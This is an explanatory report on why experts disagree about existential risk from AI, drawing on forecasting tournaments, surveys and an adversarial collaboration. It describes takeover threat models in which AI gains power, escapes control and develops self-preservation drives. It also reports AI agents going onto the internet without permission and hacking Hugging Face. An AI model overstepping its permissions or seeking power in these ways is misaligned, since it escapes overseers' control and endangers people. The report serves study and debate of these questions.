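# Fear and dismissal of advanced AI: do the two sides differ over facts, or in social worlds and perceived risk?

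## The two camps and four explanations of why they differ

The debate over existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) concerns whether future AI systems could cause human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Researchers call either outcome an existential catastrophe, though the wording of the definition varies between studies. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a 2023 project in which one group put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and another put it at 0.12%, or about one in 830. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the project, recruited people because they disagreed, so the figures show how far apart informed people can be but not how many hold either view.

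Past cases can't settle the matter because human extinction by AI has no record comparable to the one insurers use to estimate a driver's risk from similar drivers. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 and warned of AI's dangers, is nearly as cautious about the numbers. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes him as calling a 10% chance "not unreasonable" and adding that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

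An outsider therefore mostly has to decide whom to believe, and that choice depends partly on why the two sides differ. If one side has seen evidence that the other lacks, the outsider should lean towards the better-informed side. If both have seen the same evidence but start from different assumptions, the outsider should examine those assumptions. And if people mostly took their estimates from their friends, a hundred people's estimates may be little more informative than one person's.

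The Institute called its two groups "concerned" and "skeptical", and this report uses those names for the wider debate too, without implying that either side is right. The concerned think AI catastrophe has a substantial probability, while the sceptics think its probability is very low.

### The case for catastrophe and the case for doubt

The concerned start from what the leading AI companies are trying to build. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said that the field aims at superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than all humans, and that nobody knows how to build it safely. In the longer argument, AI systems come to exceed human abilities in every domain that matters, and some develop goals that their makers did not intend. These systems gain enough power to act on those goals, and society fails to stop them in time.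 The concerned group in the 2023 project cited as a precedent the arrival of humans, which drove large mammals to extinction on most continents. Proponents also argue that nobody could repair the mistake, because a superintelligent system would respond too quickly and too cleverly. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) identifies this as the reason they want to act before the danger is visible.

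Sceptics usually deny one of the middle steps. Narayanan and Kapoor do so in detail in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They accept that AI capabilities will probably go on increasing indefinitely, but doubt that capability turns into power by itself. A technology changes the world when organisations adopt it, and adoption takes decades. Electric generators, for example, had been in use for nearly 40 years before they showed up in productivity figures, because owners first had to redesign their factories. In the meantime, people can limit what AI systems can do through audits, monitoring, restricted access and automatic cut-offs, and Narayanan and Kapoor think such limits can work even on a system whose goals are wrong. Many sceptics in the 2023 project reasoned more generally that the world usually changes slowly and that long theoretical arguments are a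 poor guide to the future.

### The camps in autumn 2026

The dispute reached a peak in September 2026, and TPR's guide to the factions, *The AI safety debate is confusing*, recounts what led up to it. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had gone onto the internet without permission. In one case, swarms of OpenAI's agents had hacked the software platform Hugging Face. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the companies of gambling with people's lives. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and other chief executives then called for a slowdown.

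Africanews, in its own guide that month, described two opposing camps and a cautious middle. Its "doomers" include Amodei, Hinton, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who has warned of extinction for two decades. Most of them work in AI companies, universities, or both. Some have estimated the risk, including Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. The other camp, the accelerationists, wants AI built as quickly as possible. It includes the investor Marc Andreessen and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips. Google, Microsoft and Amazon are in the middle; they talk about safety and work to keep regulation light.

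Many people in the debate do not fit on the single line from fear to dismissal that this arrangement suggests. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, calls the danger of an AI takeover overblown, yet he told TVW that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger". The AI ethics camp, whose best-known member is the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, worries about biased hiring systems, mass surveillance and exploited workers, and some of its members regard talk of extinction as a distraction from these harms. Newport is both dismissive and worried in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*. He thinks superintelligence is imaginary and the experiments done in pursuit of it are reckless. Narayanan and Kapoor object to being called sceptics, since they compare AI with electricity and expect its effects to be profound. They also decline to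 put a probability on extinction, so they belong with the sceptics only loosely.

People who think doom is unlikely can still think AI is very powerful. In *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, the podcaster Liron Shapira debated Prakash Narayanan, a techno-optimist who expects AI to begin improving itself within a year and thinks it may already be smarter than any individual human. Narayanan nevertheless puts the probability of doom by 2050 at "literally zero". He argues that many AI systems will compete in a market where somebody has to pay for every data centre, and that this will keep any one of them from taking control of the future. He and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, have similar views of the technology's power but disagree about what it will lead to. Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity by the mid-2030s.

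The two camps also don't follow party lines. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, and the socialist senator Bernie Sanders appeared at the same Washington conference in September to demand restrictions on AI. TPR found Trump's own coalition split, with his advisers in favour of speed and part of his base afraid for jobs, children and religious values. Bannon and Sanders's agreement shows only that people with opposed politics can want the same restrictions. They may have quite different dangers in mind, and people can want AI restricted without expecting it to cause extinction.

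Each side already has a theory of why the other believes what it does. Accelerationists describe the doomers as a well-financed "cult", or as a front for companies that want regulation to crush their rivals. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes the technology critic Paris Marx, who calls the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that advertises the companies' products. The doomers can answer that Andreessen and his allies make their fortunes from the technology they defend. None of these claims about causes comes with a test, and testing them requires a clearer list of possible causes.

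### Four explanations

People may differ because they have different evidence. An employee of an AI company works with systems that outsiders have never seen, while a professional forecaster may know far more about how often confident predictions of upheaval have failed. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)? (2025)*, a survey of AI experts, found that many skilled machine-learning researchers had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least about them were also the least concerned. This gives the explanation some support, but the survey cannot show which came first. Ignorance may have kept these experts calm, but people who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about its dangers.

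Different background assumptions could divide people who have read the same things. A background assumption is a general belief about how the world works, such as "large changes are usually slow", and it shapes how people interpret evidence. For example, when OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, many people found it disappointing and warmed to the idea of AI as normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) rejected this support in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They expect slow change because adoption is slow, so the strength of a new model neither confirms nor refutes their view. Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect progress to accelerate sharply once AI automates AI research, as they explain in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. For someone who expects this, the strength of each new model matters a good deal because it is evidence of how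 near that automation is.

A third possible explanation is perceived risk, which is how dangerous something seems to a person, including feelings that a probability leaves out. Psychologists began studying it after the public turned against nuclear power, which most experts considered safe. They found that dread, the sense that a hazard is catastrophic and beyond control, raises perceived risk. They also found that people who like a technology tend to judge its benefits high and its dangers low. The accelerationists would fit this pattern, since they expect AI to bring medical advances, growth and an end to dangerous work, and they play down its risks. The pattern alone does not show that enthusiasm caused their low estimate of the risks, because someone who had concluded on good grounds that AI was safe would also be freer to welcome it.

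The last explanation is social, and one part of it concerns cultural values. The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky proposed that people choose which dangers to fear in ways that defend their form of social life. Someone who distrusts big corporations might find AI alarming because corporations make it, and someone who prizes free enterprise might hear every warning as a pretext for regulation. The other part concerns a person's teachers, colleagues, friends and employers. Wennerberg describes asking, at a talk by Marx, why activists against extinction and protesters against data centres have so little to do with each other. The audience laughed. This is weak evidence, but it gives an idea of what a person in that audience might risk by taking extinction seriously.

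The evidence from the 2023 project is stronger, though still only suggestive. Rosenberg and colleagues looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's view of the larger dispute. For both groups, one highly informative crux was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. This could reflect either group loyalty or sensible trust in well-informed colleagues.

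### Two meanings of "worldview"

Writers on AI often say that the two sides have different worldviews, which can mean different background assumptions or different cultural values. Rosenberg and colleagues use the word in the first sense. Their examples are the sceptics' assumption that the world usually changes slowly and the concerned group's assumption that a more intelligent species tends to displace a less intelligent one. Both are factual claims that historical evidence could support or undermine, and a person could hold either one while wanting any kind of society.

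In research on cultural values, the same word means a preference for how people should live together, for instance with more hierarchy or more equality, or with more weight on the individual or on the group. Evidence about the speed of past technologies doesn't change such a preference.

Narayanan and Kapoor's usage covers both. They define a worldview as a bundle of assumptions, vocabulary, interpretations of evidence, methods, predictions and "(possibly) values", which reinforce one another. This suits their purpose of explaining why opponents talk past each other, but it blurs a distinction that a search for causes needs. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply from the *AI 2027* side, is also mixed. It argues against six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses. Some are plainly about how the world works, such as the thesis that advanced AI will spread slowly. Others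 are about priorities, such as the thesis that society should not prepare for risks that are insufficiently immediate. Two people who agreed on every fact could still disagree about how much to spend now against a distant danger, because the answer depends partly on what they value.

It is clearer to call beliefs about how the world works "background assumptions" and preferences about how society should be organised "cultural worldviews". The two may go together, but using one word for both would assume this without evidence.

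### What each explanation predicts

The explanations predict different research findings. Cultural values and social circles need separate rows because they can pull one person in opposite directions. For example, someone who believes in free markets may work among people who want AI development stopped.

| Explanation | What researchers should find if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
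| Different evidence | The gap narrows once both sides have studied the same material | The gap stays open after long and serious exchange |
| Different background assumptions | The gap survives shared evidence and follows general beliefs, such as how fast societies change or how far to trust a long argument | People who share these general beliefs remain just as far apart on AI |
| Different perceived risk | Estimates of catastrophe rise with dread and fall with perceived benefit | People with the same feelings about AI give widely different estimates |
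| Different cultural values | A person's view of AI matches that person's views of unrelated risks, such as nuclear power or climate change | Views of AI cut across views of other risks |
| Different social circles | Estimates follow peers, training and employer | Colleagues with the same training are as divided as everyone else |

No single result can show which explanation in this table is right. If a gap survives shared evidence, the first explanation becomes less likely, but the result doesn't help us choose among the other four, which all predicted it. Testing the prediction about background assumptions also requires evidence from outside AI, because someone who trusts long theoretical arguments on every subject has a general habit of mind, while someone who trusts them only when they end in AI catastrophe may be protecting a favourite conclusion. Rosenberg and colleagues list as an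 open question whether the two groups would differ in the same way in other debates.

The causes are also hard to separate. A safety researcher's estimate of the risk may correlate with where she works because she wants to agree with her colleagues, because she sees the evidence there, or because she was already worried and chose the job for that reason. University training gives people facts and assumptions along with friends. A person can also dread AI because she has concluded from evidence that it is likely to kill her.

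All the explanations can therefore be partly true, and how much each one explains may differ between the two sides and from one pair of opponents to another. Background assumptions may account for most of the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Kapoor, who have discussed their differences in print and co-written an article about what they agree on. Such assumptions may account for much less of the disagreement between a street protester and a venture capitalist who have never read each other's arguments.

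## Stating what is in dispute and sorting each side's reasons

Two people who put "AI risk" at 10% and 1% might not disagree. One may mean that humans will lose control of some AI systems this century, and the other that AI will kill everybody. We need to specify the outcome, the date and the scale for comparing their estimates before we ask what reasons lie behind each one.

### Outcome, date and scale

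People use "catastrophe" for different but overlapping outcomes. Suppose AI systems took permanent control of the world and kept humans alive in comfort. A question about extinction would not cover this case. The philosopher Toby Ord would presumably count it, because he defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential", and he gives a 10% chance of one caused by AI by 2120. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith put the chance that AI systems seek power in unintended and very damaging ways by 2070 at about 14%, and the chance of an existential catastrophe at 5%. A sceptic could accept the 14% and still give existential catastrophe one chance in a thousand, because she expects people to regain control. She and Carlsmith would then agree on the chance of damaging power-seeking but differ fiftyfold on the chance of existential catastrophe. Disagreement can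 also narrow when a question covers more outcomes and a longer period. Rosenberg and colleagues asked their two groups about a wide set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, and the answers were much closer than those about 2100.

Some of the best evidence on how these choices change a gap comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, the year before its project with concerned and sceptical groups. About half of the 169 participants were experts on AI and other threats. The rest were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions about world events. Over four stages, participants refined their forecasts and written reasons in teams, and the Institute gave prizes for good reasons. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, lists Ord's and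 Carlsmith's figures beside those results.

Rewarding accuracy was harder because, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out, nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. For dates after 2030, the Institute therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer. They scored higher the closer these predictions were to the answers those groups gave.

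The table gives the median estimates of about 30 AI experts and 88 superforecasters. The last two columns show the ratio and the difference between the two groups' medians.

| Outcome caused by AI | By | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% | 35 | 0.34 |
| | 2050 | 5% | 0.73% | 7 | 4.3 |
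| | 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | 6 | 9.9 |
| Fewer than 5,000 humans remain | 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 200 | 0.02 |
| | 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 37 | 1.1 |
| | 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 8 | 2.6 |

The experts' estimate for extinction by 2030 is 200 times the superforecasters', but the two differ by only a fiftieth of a percentage point. Their estimate for the deaths of a tenth of humanity by 2100 is about six times the superforecasters', a difference of almost ten points. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention needs the difference, because each added point of probability raises the expected loss. The ratio is more useful for working out how much evidence would bring the sides together. For instance, moving a sceptic from 0.12% to 20% would take evidence about 200 times as probable if catastrophe is coming as if it is not.

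Even the format of the answer can change people's estimates of extinction risk. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed to a result in the full study. Members of the public who gave their estimates as odds ("one in so many") put the risk about a million times lower than those who gave percentages. An employee of the Institute replied, in a personal capacity, that the effect was probably weaker in the tournament itself, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect much smaller than a factor of a million could still matter.

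The experts were also an unusual sample. Readers of the announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. They also noted that 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that has long taken AI risk seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts' 3% figure therefore reflects the views of one set of volunteers, and specialists who stayed away might have answered differently.

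Reciprocal scoring appears to favour the lower estimates, but a high score may partly reflect familiarity with the superforecasters. The best-scoring fifth of the AI experts, only five people, had a median estimate of 0.24% for extinction by 2100. The superforecasters outscored the experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who form a small group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which later scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, found no clear correlation between short-range accuracy and views of long-run risk.

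### What a single probability leaves out

Some critics think even a carefully worded question about probability is the wrong one to ask. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that a single number mixes up randomness with ignorance. In his example, you have seen three of a die's six faces, one with a star and two blank. If asked how likely a star is, you might answer one in three, the share among the faces you have seen. If asked how strongly the evidence supports a star, you would answer one in six, because you know of only one. If asked whether a star could come up, you would answer four in six, since the three hidden faces might all have stars.

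Lohn calls the second answer Belief and the third Plausibility. Both terms come from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics that treats ignorance separately from chance. He proposes that experts on AI risk give three numbers that add up to one: their certainty that catastrophe will happen (C), their certainty that it will not (N), and their ignorance (I). Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I, or everything the evidence against catastrophe has not ruled out. He calculates probability as C / (C + N), which leaves out ignorance.

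This allows one probability to stand for very different states of mind. For example, two experts can both report a 25% chance of catastrophe. The one with the numbers 0.25, 0.75 and 0 has all the information she needs and thinks catastrophe fairly unlikely, while the one with 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996 knows almost nothing.

It also changes what the gap between the two groups in the 2023 project might consist of. Lohn takes their estimates from the start of that project, which were 25% and 0.1%. He points out that both could go with exactly the same Belief:

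| | Certain of catastrophe | Certain of no catastrophe | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% |
| Sceptical | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% |

Lohn does not claim that these were the groups' real views. If they were, the groups would agree about the evidence for catastrophe but disagree about the evidence against it and about how much anyone knows. Because the groups cited different precedents, he expects the concerned to be more certain of catastrophe and the sceptics more certain of safety, but nobody asked them the questions needed to check this.

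His method has weaknesses, most of which he admits. Experts must still quantify what they may have no means of quantifying, and they have had less practice giving Belief and Plausibility than giving probabilities. The results also depend heavily on how an analyst treats the rest of each expert's view. For example, if two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe and the rest of each view is treated as ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If the rest is treated as certainty that nothing will happen, one standard rule gives about 4%. The method also doesn't define the outcome being estimated. Lohn describes the same 25% once as the chance of "existential catastrophe" and once as the chance of "extinction".

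The reply in defence of probabilities is that without them nobody can say where a disagreement lies. "A real possibility" could describe 20% or 0.12%. With numbers, one can also ask people to assume that part of the dispute is settled and watch what happens to the rest. In a survey after the tournament, the Institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), in this case AI cheap and able enough to replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The ratio between them fell from about nine to six. Doubt about whether such AI will arrive in time therefore explains some of the gap but leaves most of it standing. (Only 20 or so experts answered, and the wording of the extinction question had changed slightly, so the exact ratios deserve little weight.)

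The two positions are compatible. Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, and also to ask how strong the evidence for catastrophe is and how strong the evidence against it is. Someone who answers all three questions reveals much more about her reasons than someone who answers one.

### Breaking an estimate into steps

Another way to locate a disagreement is to divide the path to catastrophe into steps. The following example is invented, with probabilities chosen to reproduce the 2023 project's figures of 20% and 0.12%. Each probability assumes that the steps above it have happened.

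| Step | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| AI more capable than humans exists by 2100 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Some of these systems pursue goals that their makers did not intend | 0.6 | 0.11 |
| They gain enough power to act on those goals | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| Society fails to stop them before a catastrophe | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| All four | 20% | 0.12% |

Ana and Ben agree about how powerful AI will become. On each of the other steps they differ by a factor of between four and seven, and these moderate differences multiply to a factor of about 170. If Ana persuaded Ben to accept her 0.6 for unintended goals, his total would rise only to 0.65%, and hers would still be about thirty times higher. This may be part of why people who win an argument about AI so seldom feel that they have won the dispute.

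The steps also show how people with the same total can differ. Another sceptic could accept all of Ana's figures except the last, and put that at 0.0044 because she thinks society nearly always reacts in time. She would also arrive at 0.12%. Arguing about the goals of AI systems might help with Ben, but not with her, because she already agrees with Ana about them.

Multiplication has a serious weakness, which is that people find it hard to assume the earlier steps when they estimate the later ones. Suppose Ben reached 0.11 by thinking about each step separately, and suppose that all three depend on how fast AI improves. He gives a 10% chance to very fast progress, in which each step has a probability of 0.65, and a 90% chance to slower progress, in which each has 0.05. The average for any single step is still 0.11:

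0.1 × 0.65 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.11

The chance that all three happen, however, is

0.1 × 0.65³ + 0.9 × 0.05³ ≈ 0.028

Multiplying three probabilities of 0.11 gives only 0.0013. With the 0.9 for powerful AI included, Ben's total becomes 2.5%, about twenty times his first answer, though his estimate for each step taken alone hasn't changed. Dependence can also lower the total. If AI systems with bad goals misbehave early and visibly, people may respond more strongly, making the last step less likely once the second has happened.

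The number of steps also affects the estimate. Carlsmith's 14% comes from multiplying four probabilities (0.65, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.65). Someone who divided the same story into ten steps and gave each a probability of 0.8, which seems confident, would get 11%, and people who avoid figures close to 1 can lower any total by adding steps. But a long argument does have more places where it can fail. A product also covers only one route to the outcome, so the chances of other routes have to be added. Tournament participants mentioned biological weapons, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, among other means, and some added that an AI system might need to succeed only once.

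### The reasons people give

Once the estimates concern the same outcome, each reason can be sorted by the step it affects. Hadshar sorts the tournament teams' arguments in roughly this way. Some concern whether advanced AI will arrive at all. Those who expected it pointed to fast recent progress, and those who doubted it pointed to the poor record of past forecasts about AI. Other arguments concern how an AI system could kill everyone. This would be extremely difficult to organise, and millions of people live in remote places that the system would have little reason to attack. That is a good objection to extinction, but it does almost nothing to rule out the deaths of a tenth of humanity. The teams also disagreed about whether humans would hand control of critical systems to AI. One side expected them to do so because it would be much more efficient, and the other expected them to hold back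 because it would look dangerous.

Hadshar's headings sort arguments by subject. Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, sorted them by the kind of claim they contain, because different kinds call for different remedies. Research may settle a dispute about causes, while a dispute about values may need a compromise. Their material was 463 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, whose guests have included many of the best-known people on both sides. They treated each opinion as a conclusion resting on a chain of premises, and they put every premise into one of five types:

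- definitional, about what a word means;
- factual, about what is or was the case;
- forecast, about what will be the case;
- causal, about what brings about or prevents what;
- moral, about what is good or bad.

Two language models independently extracted the premises from summaries of each conversation, including unstated ones that the argument needed, and a third compared and combined their work. All three agreed at least 75% of the time. This produced 1,130 conclusions about the risks and effects of AI, which the researchers marked as optimistic, pessimistic or neutral. They then paired optimistic and pessimistic arguments on the same topic and looked for the point where their reasoning first diverged.

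On extinction, the two sides usually disagreed about causes and forecasts, especially about design and emergence in complex systems. Designers can build a safe system if they determine what it does, but good intentions at the start may not be enough if important properties emerge that no designer could foresee. Yann LeCun, a clear example of the design view, argued that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, that engineers can control behaviour through design, and that AI will become safe gradually, as jet engines did over decades of improvement. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist on the concerned side, concluded that nobody could adequately control a superintelligent system. Truong and colleagues found no significant disagreement about moral values behind the dispute.

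That last result is less surprising than it sounds, because hardly anyone in the debate thinks human extinction would be good. Moral premises therefore matter little in an argument about how likely extinction is.

The finding about causes also needs some caution. Truong and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models diagnosed conflicts almost as well as people did but attributed too many of them to causal beliefs. Their own main result leans the same way. The types of premise are also sometimes hard to tell apart. The models labelled LeCun's claim that design can control behaviour as factual, though it looks causal by the researchers' own definition. This may not matter much for the broad conclusion, since factual, forecast and causal premises are all claims about how the world works, unlike moral ones.

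### Tools and agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of researchers, found much the same division by a different method. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people with training or publications in machine learning, most of whom had published at a leading conference, and 111 replied. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of whom came from a single fellowship programme. They rated their agreement with nine statements and said how well they knew eight technical terms.

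The answers formed two clusters. The first, which Field calls "AI as controllable tool", links the views that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated with a wish for AGI sooner. The second, "AI as uncontrollable agent", links the view that advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control with support for more work on safety. These are clusters of opinions, not two kinds of people. Field drew a link between two answers when their correlation reached 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. How likely people thought catastrophe was and how much attention they thought it deserved were also only loosely related. 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated, yet 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at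 least about a fifth must have agreed with both.

The tool and agent views correspond closely to design and emergence. Podcast guests and surveyed researchers thus both seem to divide over whether a very capable system will do what its makers intend. This question is a good candidate for the largest stated disagreement, although some sceptics, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, make arguments that don't depend on it.

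The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with AI safety. Of the whole sample, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Field concludes that explaining such concepts better should come first. But the correlation cannot show that teaching people the concepts would worry them. Worried people may read more, or knowledge and concern may both come from the same surroundings. A safety fellowship, for example, attracts people who are already concerned and teaches them the vocabulary. The ten or so safety researchers in the sample could have produced part of the correlation by themselves.

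It is also unclear what familiarity with the terms measures, since people who were worried about AI coined most of them. People who know the vocabulary of astrology are probably more likely to believe in it, but no one would infer that disbelievers lack evidence. The comparison is unfair to AI safety in one respect, because some of its ideas are arguments that an outsider can check. Still, someone can know the name of an argument without finding it convincing. The most concerned respondents, for their part, were slightly less familiar with concepts from practical machine learning. A sceptic could argue from this that fear comes from knowing too little about how the systems work, and the survey would support that claim about as well as it supports Field's.

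### Who bears the burden of proof

Two people can agree on every premise and still each think the burden of proof is on the other. Sceptics often say that a claim as extraordinary as human extinction needs strong evidence, and that without it the reasonable estimate of the risk is close to zero. People who are worried about AI reply that anyone trying to build superhuman AI should have to show it is safe.

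Lohn's two extra questions help explain why this argument is not resolved. Sceptics ask how strong the evidence for catastrophe is, while the concerned ask how strong the evidence against it is. When little is known, the evidence may be weak both ways. Each side can then correctly say that the other has not made its case, and whichever side gets to assign the burden of proof wins by default.

Part of the trouble is that "burden of proof" covers both what to believe and what to do. On belief, the sceptics rightly point out that anyone can describe a catastrophe nobody can disprove, and that we can't give every such catastrophe a 10% probability. The usual solution is to start from a low prior, the probability one gives a claim before seeing new evidence. How low it should be depends on what one compares AI with. Predictions that a new technology would end the world have all failed so far,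 but less intelligent species have often done badly after encountering more intelligent ones. Neither comparison is obviously the right one, and saying that the other side bears the burden of proof doesn't help to choose between them. An estimate of 0.1% is also a confident claim. It implies that everything turns out well enough in 999 out of 1,000 situations like ours, and the person who makes it owes reasons just as much as the person who says 20%.

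For actions, societies do assign a burden of proof, based on how much harm a mistake would do. A drug company has to show that a medicine is safe before selling it, but a restaurant owner does not have to prove before opening that nobody will choke. The concerned can argue that AI is more like the medicine, and that nobody could learn from a first mistake that killed everyone. Sceptics can reply that delay also harms people if AI would have cured their diseases, and that a rule against anything not yet proved safe would have stopped many useful technologies. These are partly disagreements about values. A study that codes only stated premises may miss them, because people seldom say which kind of error they would rather make.

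The tournament offers some evidence that people's answers to one of the two questions don't determine their answers to the other. When asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks, both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters put the chance of extinction by AI at well under 1%. Both groups also gave AI the largest share of 100 new researchers' time. The superforecasters put nuclear war first only when the closing survey asked how they would spend $50 billion in a world with no existing protection.

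### Reasons and causes

This sorting relies on the reasons people state, which may not be what produced their beliefs. Truong and colleagues assume only that speakers try to be coherent, not that they are sincere, and make no claim about where the differences in reasoning came from. Their data contain a hint that the stated premises don't fully explain the conclusions, because guests' conclusions varied with their profession, which presumably none of them offered as a premise. Guests from the media, public life and government reached pessimistic conclusions about AI significantly more often than academics did. Technology executives did so somewhat less often than academics, though that difference was only marginally significant.

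A stronger hint comes from the tournament, where the Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher ones for biological threats and nuclear weapons. Arguments about whether machines will develop their own goals cannot explain why someone worries more about nuclear war. Something more general must be involved, perhaps a belief about how fragile civilisation is or a temperament that makes every danger seem more likely.

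In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried others were. The researchers think that people look for evidence that confirms their views when their forecasts won't be tested soon. This fits the data, but the extreme forecasts could also have a simpler explanation. Someone who sincerely expects the danger to come with much more powerful systems should predict little harm in the short run and a lot later. However, this doesn't explain why these participants overestimated how worried others were.

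We can still partly test a person's own account of her reasons. If a sceptic says that her low estimate of the risk depends on AI arriving gradually, she ought to raise it when she imagines AI arriving suddenly. If she keeps the same number and finds a new reason for it, the first reason was probably not why her estimate was low.

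## Giving both sides the same evidence

Suppose two people each think AI catastrophe has a 5% chance of happening. One then learns of evidence that is five times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not, and the other learns of equally strong evidence against it. Their estimates become about 21% and 1%. If they then share their evidence, the two pieces cancel out and both people return to 5%.

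If the concerned and the sceptics differ in this way, a long exchange should bring their views together. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved that rational people cannot disagree at all if they share the same priors and everyone knows everyone else's estimate, knows that the others know it, and so on. Real people may not meet these conditions, and *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of identical priors is especially doubtful. Exchange can also fail because people have evidence they can't pass on, such as years of experience or a look at an unreleased AI system, or because they don't listen. A fair test must at least make sure that both sides listen.

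### Eight weeks of exchange

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the full account of the 2023 project that produced the estimates of 20% and 0.12%. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together and try to agree in advance on what evidence would change each side's mind. The institute was responding to complaints about the 2022 tournament. Some readers had suspected that the superforecasters never properly took in the arguments for AI risk, and others suspected that the experts spent too much time among people who agreed with them.

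The Institute recruited eleven people for each side. The sceptics had all put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% in the tournament, where they stood out for their written reasoning and cooperative manner. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. For the concerned group, the Institute wanted people likely to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. It began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the project, and then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. Several of these people also had strong forecasting records.

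Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the two groups argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and then looked for the cruxes of their disagreement. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls. As extra preparation, the sceptics read Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* series and other material on AI risk, and most of them attended three question-and-answer sessions with experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The Institute asked everyone for three to ten hours a week and paid by the hour. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

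Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse counted as unrecoverable if it began before 2100 and kept either annual world output below $1 trillion (in 2022 dollars) or the human population below one million for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left people alive and comfortable would not count as a catastrophe.

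| Chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned, at the start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned, at the end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics, at the start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Sceptics, at the end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The medians moved slightly towards each other, but the sceptics' mean moved away. Views within each group also varied more than the medians show, since the least worried member of the concerned group finished at 2.4% and the most worried sceptic at 2%.

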